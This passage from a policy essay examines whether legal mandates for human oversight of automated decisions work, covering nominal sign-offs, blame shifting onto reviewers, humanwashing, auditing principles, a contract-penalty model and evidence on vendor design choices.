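Defenders of mandatory review first argue that it removes a competitive disadvantage. A bank that has an officer review its doubtful files is slower and spends more on labour than a rival with an autonomous system. Both banks might prefer a market in which doubtful files are properly reviewed, but neither wants to be the only one paying for it. If the law makes both pay, a bank no longer loses customers because its system asks an officer to review a file. Vendors can then compete on how well their systems choose which files an officer sees.

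Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that when the law doesn't address human involvement, the market replaces people where machines are faster or cheaper. Their examples include stock trading in millionths of a second and YouTube, which removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, some 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. Managers can present removing human reviewers as a duty to shareholders. A legislature that sets no rule is still making a choice, and it could instead require a person to approve every trade, for example.

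This is a good argument for a legal minimum, but that minimum is only as strict as the cheapest arrangement a regulator accepts. If regulators accept a ten-second click, a bank that properly reviews its doubtful files still spends far more than a rival that only clicks. Defenders can fairly reply that this calls for better enforcement and better rules, such as California's insurance law, which lists what the clinician must consider.

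The legal minimum may also bind providers but not deployers. The AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether this clearly obliges them to set up complex oversight arrangements. If it does not, a retailer could buy software that can hold back doubtful applicants and leave that function switched off.

### Signatures and blame

The critics' best argument is that the law often gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who has no power. Crootof and colleagues describe three benefits. A company may escape heavier regulation, as it could under a literal reading of the GDPR, pass liability to the reviewer, or make a decision harder to challenge in court. In Houston, teachers successfully challenged a secret algorithm that rated their work because they could not see how it reached its results. Such a claim is weaker when an official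 formally makes the decision.

Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices something algorithms do badly, adds a person who does it well, and expects the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems. For example, the reviewer may stop paying attention because the machine is usually right.

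The reviewer may then take the blame for a failure he could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information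 in a control room that other people had designed. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

People seem ready to assign blame in this way. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises studies in which participants blamed humans for crashes even when automation had limited their ability to intervene. In one study, participants held occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the danger.

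*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same in medicine. If a chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the nurse who was supposed to check the recommendation will take the blame, while the provider disclaims responsibility. Providers of consumer chatbots already tell users to check important answers, as Mitchell and colleagues note, which makes each user an untrained, unpaid reviewer.

A nominal sign-off has commercial value to a vendor beyond compliance because it shifts blame to the reviewer. Suppose an autonomous system's mistakes would cost its vendor €200,000 a year in claims, and a contract makes the customer's reviewer responsible for half that cost. The vendor saves €100,000 and can lower its price. A vendor whose system stops to ask gains less from such a clause if its system causes fewer mistakes, and the oversight mandate then gives a financial advantage to the design it was meant to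 restrain.

How far this happens depends on who the reviewer is. Patients sue doctors, and prosecutors charge drivers, including the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. People rarely sue a bank clerk, because the bank has the money and is usually liable for what its staff do. The Amsterdam court likewise held Uber responsible, not its risk team. The crumple zone is therefore a greater danger to reviewers who are customers or independent professionals than to employees, although an employee can still lose her job.

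A company can also profit from the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. It means describing a system in language that makes it look safe without disclosing what the human does. They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, an operator receives information and sends back an instruction, as when someone steers a robot remotely. When colleagues keep someone "in the loop", they give her information but don't expect her to act on it. A company can therefore advertise a "human in the loop" who only receives information, and let buyers assume that she sends instructions to the system.

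Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they regard the claim of human oversight as probable humanwashing. That judgment may be unfair to a company whose good reviewers nobody has studied, but the questions are sensible for a buyer, who can ask the vendor for a test.

The critics disagree about the remedy. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should recognise that some arrangements give reviewers far more influence than others, and assign responsibility accordingly. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the reviewer to the people who build the system. This would remove the vendor's gain from having a reviewer to blame, but it wouldn't by itself protect systems that ask, because a vendor with an accurate autonomous system could pay for its few mistakes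 and keep the design unchanged.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to add people in fields such as health care and transport, where she sees significant evidence that automation works well. On this view, turning a nominal sign-off into a real one could worsen results. Like the experiments in which reviewers made results worse, this objection is weaker against selective review.

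### Distrusting the overseers

Another position accepts that human reviewers often fail, but keeps them and has others check them. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows this idea from democratic theory. Elections, juries and independent courts are designed on the assumption that people with power may be incompetent or corrupt, and citizens can trust a government more because these checks exist. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* similarly treats distrust as socially useful when institutions channel it through proper oversight. Research that Laux cites found that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human does nothing, the mandate has not only wasted a salary but also made the public less careful.

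He distinguishes overseers who can influence the original decision, such as a loan officer, from those who audit it or hear appeals afterwards. Both can lack skill or have bad incentives. An auditor who wants next year's contract may go easy on the company that pays her.

His six principles respond to these weaknesses:

- Institutions should justify their oversight, preferably with tests showing that it works.
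- Auditors should rotate, so that they don't become dependent on one client.
- Groups should take some decisions, because one member's bias or bad motive may not be shared by the others.
- No overseeing body should have unlimited powers.
- People should be able to hold overseers to account, including in court.
- Oversight should be transparent.

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is more independent than the old one but knows less about the system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

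Laux argues that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches would need a third person if its purpose were better judgement. In the earlier example, two reviewers who each err independently 20% of the time let through only 4% of false matches, but if they misjudge true matches as often, they also reject 36% of those. With three reviewers voting by majority, both figures are about 10%. The third reviewer therefore makes the group more accurate overall, but the two-person rule protects better against wrongful arrest. The Act's choice is defensible if false matches do much more harm than missed ones.

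The bank could act on distrust of the clerk for about €1,300 a year by having a second officer independently read 200 of the clerk's approvals. If such audits raised the yearly chance of exposing the clerk from one in twenty to one in two, the fine needed to make real review of doubtful files worthwhile would fall from about €1.8 million to €178,000. This assumes the bank can't choose a friendly auditor or keep the results to itself. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, which have to justify themselves to voters, but a private firm would need a supervisor to demand the audit.

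### How large a penalty a court would enforce

Contracts could also make empty oversight expensive. In September 2026 Bauer published a formal model of this possibility, based on damages that a provider promises to a client rather than on regulators' fines. The client buys work produced by AI, such as an audit, and the provider says that competent people stand ready to rescue the work when the AI fails. Since the client can't see whether these people exist, the provider offers to pay a large sum if the work fails. If the sum is large enough, the promise would be too expensive for a provider without such people, so the client can tell which providers have them.

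The sum has to exceed the loss because a client can't prove every failure. Let *p* be the chance of proving a failure and *s* the share of that chance that disappears because the AI that checks the work makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced it. The smallest promise that works, as a multiple of the loss, is

m = 1 / (p(1 − s))

With *p* at 85% and *s* at 40%, the client can prove 51% of failures, so the provider has to promise to pay 1.96 times the loss. The provider must also be able to pay that amount, from its own capital or through insurance, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

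Courts limit such promises. Since a Supreme Court judgment of 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects, and this interest can go beyond compensation. Bauer's model rests on three assumptions about what happens next:

- If a court recognises real human backup as a legitimate interest, it enforces the clause in full, which in the English version of the model means four times the loss. Otherwise it awards only the loss.
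- A court recognises the interest only where promises of the size that the market expects courts to enforce would actually distinguish real backup from empty claims.
- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, so the necessary multiple differs too.

Expectations about the courts then help to determine what the courts do. If F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* or less is enough, a market that expects *m* will next see an average of

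D(m) = 1 + 3F(m)

Suppose lawyers expect courts to enforce twice the loss. On Bauer's figures, that is enough in about 46% of cases. Courts enforce the fourfold promise in those cases and only compensation in the rest, so the average is about 2.4 times the loss. Lawyers then raise their expectations, and the average climbs to four times the loss. If lawyers instead start by expecting 1.6 times the loss, that is enough in only about 8% of cases, and the average falls to about 1.2 times the loss and then to the loss itself.

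The model's main result is that the English market settles on strong promises that certify real oversight if expectations are above about 1.77, and otherwise on plain compensation, under which no promise certifies anything. If insurers withdraw cover, so that providers can pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations fall below that threshold within three periods and stay there after the insurers return. A withdrawal lasting one period does no permanent damage. Bauer has in mind the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026.

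A proof checker has verified the logic of this lasting collapse, but the legal premise is untested. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, and one judgment against it would remove the strong outcome in that country. American law doesn't consider such interests, so the model predicts only compensation there. Bauer calibrated the figures from a handful of legal sources and assumptions about AI errors rather than estimating them from contracts. Companies can also avoid the doctrine by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which limits their expense from the trap to the extra drafting. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm, which would benefit from demand for certified oversight.

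The simpler part of the model is useful on its own. A promise to pay for failed oversight means little if nobody can prove the failure. The AI Act's logging duties should make proof easier, as should the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026 and which makes companies disclose evidence. If the chance of proof in the earlier example rose from 85% to 95%, the necessary multiple would fall from 1.96 to about 1.75.

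### Limits on the protection

Even a well-enforced mandate protects only the systems it covers. Article 14 does not cover the purchasing agent, and the American bank guidance does not cover agents at all. A vendor that loses sales in a regulated field can sell the same autonomous product in an unregulated one.

Some covered systems may not need to ask either. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that limits set in advance can be compatible with Article 14. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent approve claims of up to €500 by itself and reviews the limit every month. The office exercises a kind of oversight, but the agent never asks about a €499 claim. Darapaneni and colleagues would call this "over the loop". They note that it scales well but that overseers notice harm to individuals late, and they would combine it with human approval for claims that involve large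 sums or vulnerable people. If an authority accepted advance limits alone, a vendor that prefers escalation would have little advantage.

Competition from places without the rule matters less within Europe, where a foreign carmaker needs the same approval as a European one and the AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. This protection doesn't extend abroad, so a European vendor whose product always asks has to compete in America with products that don't. American rivals can also learn from a large home market before they enter Europe.

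Vendors can also meet a local mandate with a setting that applies only in that region, as Tesla did in Europe by having drivers confirm lane changes. The mandate gave Tesla no reason to design a better way of asking.

Pressure to delay or loosen a rule can reduce its effect before it applies. Suppose a vendor spent €2 million on software that holds back doubtful applicants, expecting the AI Act to add €150,000 a month to its profits from August 2026. The 16-month postponement to December 2027 would have cost it €2.4 million in expected profits, more than it invested. A careful investor will now allow for another delay. The UN loosened its rules on lane changes within months of their taking effect, and Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect.

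Requiring human oversight doesn't rule out autonomy, because a developer can build an agent to pause before an irreversible step and work alone the rest of the time. Supporters of looser rules can cite the concern, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), that such a requirement "may be fundamentally incompatible with Agentic AI systems", but this goes too far. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports an argument that if people can't effectively oversee a system, the law could treat it as a defective product. If courts accepted this, vendors would have a reason to build in a pause even where no rule requires oversight.

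### What vendors and buyers have changed

There is little direct evidence that oversight mandates have changed what vendors build, and less that they have changed what customers buy. The clearest example of a law blocking a system comes from a participant interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who worked on defence surveillance. The law in that participant's country requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which ruled out a human-on-the-loop system whatever the technology could do.

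Nearly all the participants described human in the loop as the present default, and many expected to move towards human on the loop. A participant from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at first, with their involvement gradually reduced as confidence grew. Where people are kept in the loop by a lack of confidence rather than by law, vendors of systems that ask for human approval can expect to lose their advantage as systems improve.

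American regulation of medical software shows that a rule can shape a product without ensuring that people review its output well. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, the team worked with regulators to ensure it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device, which would have needed clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. As Crootof and colleagues explain, software can qualify for the lighter treatment if its developer intends a health professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations, whether or not the professional actually does so.

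Liability has also influenced vendors. The developer of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance because the system makes diagnoses without a doctor. If insurers charged more for autonomous diagnosis than for systems that refer doubtful scans to a doctor, vendors would have a reason to choose the second design even without a mandate. Cigna's PxDx is a less encouraging example. It passed possible denials to doctors, as a rule requiring a doctor's involvement demands, but let them sign in batches.

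So far, the evidence under the AI Act shows only preparation. In a compliance checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask developers of recruitment software whether they built in mandatory human steps before putting it on the market, and whether a person intervenes after each critical stage or only at the end. Published answers from vendors would be valuable, but a checklist doesn't show that anyone has redesigned a product.

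Nobody seems to have published a study of what banks, insurers or employers bought before and after a mandate. Wilson and colleagues want surveys of how often reviewers override AI systems, and observation of reviewers' daily work. That would help separate real review from signatures, but it wouldn't show why an employer chose one product over another.

Public tenders could show this more directly, because many public bodies publish what they require from recruitment software. For the years before and after December 2027, a researcher could count how many tenders require the software to hold doubtful applications for a person to review, and how many require only an override button. Comparing them with tenders outside the EU would help separate the effect of Article 14 from a general change in what buyers want.
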